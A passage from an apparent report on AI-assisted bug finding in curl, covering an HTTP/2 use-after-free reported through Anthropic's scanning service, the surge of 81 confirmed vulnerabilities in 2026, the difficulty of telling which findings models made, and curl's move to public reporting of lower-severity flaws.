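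The same service had also found a serious flaw, a use-after-free in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. Luna Tong of Anthropic used the service to report it on 15 September. Curl could keep a reference to a transfer that the program had already released, and a malicious server might have used this to run code on the user's machine. Stenberg thought a successful attack very unlikely and a crash more likely, but he rated the flaw high, as curl had done for only two other flaws since 2021. The team shortened its release cycle by two weeks to ship the fix on 14 October. Like the Firefox flaws, this one is evidence against reading 3.

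By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the 87 from nearly seven years of its reward program. Stenberg judged that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Most of the others were presumably not memory errors, so a harness that detects only crashes would have missed many.

It is unknown how many of the 81 a model found. Stenberg wrote that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent, which he recognizes by their wording and length. Those signs show that a model helped write a report, but not whether it found the flaw, and they seldom reveal which model was used. He could not say which one Anthropic's scanner uses. His records would not distinguish a researcher who found a flaw by hand and asked a chatbot to describe it from one who let an agent do everything.

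Most of these flaws would never harm anyone. Many depend on combinations of options that no real program uses, and Stenberg would like to dismiss them. But if curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may assign one. So since 26 October the project has asked reporters to submit low- and medium-severity flaws in public, which gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them but lets outsiders help with the work.
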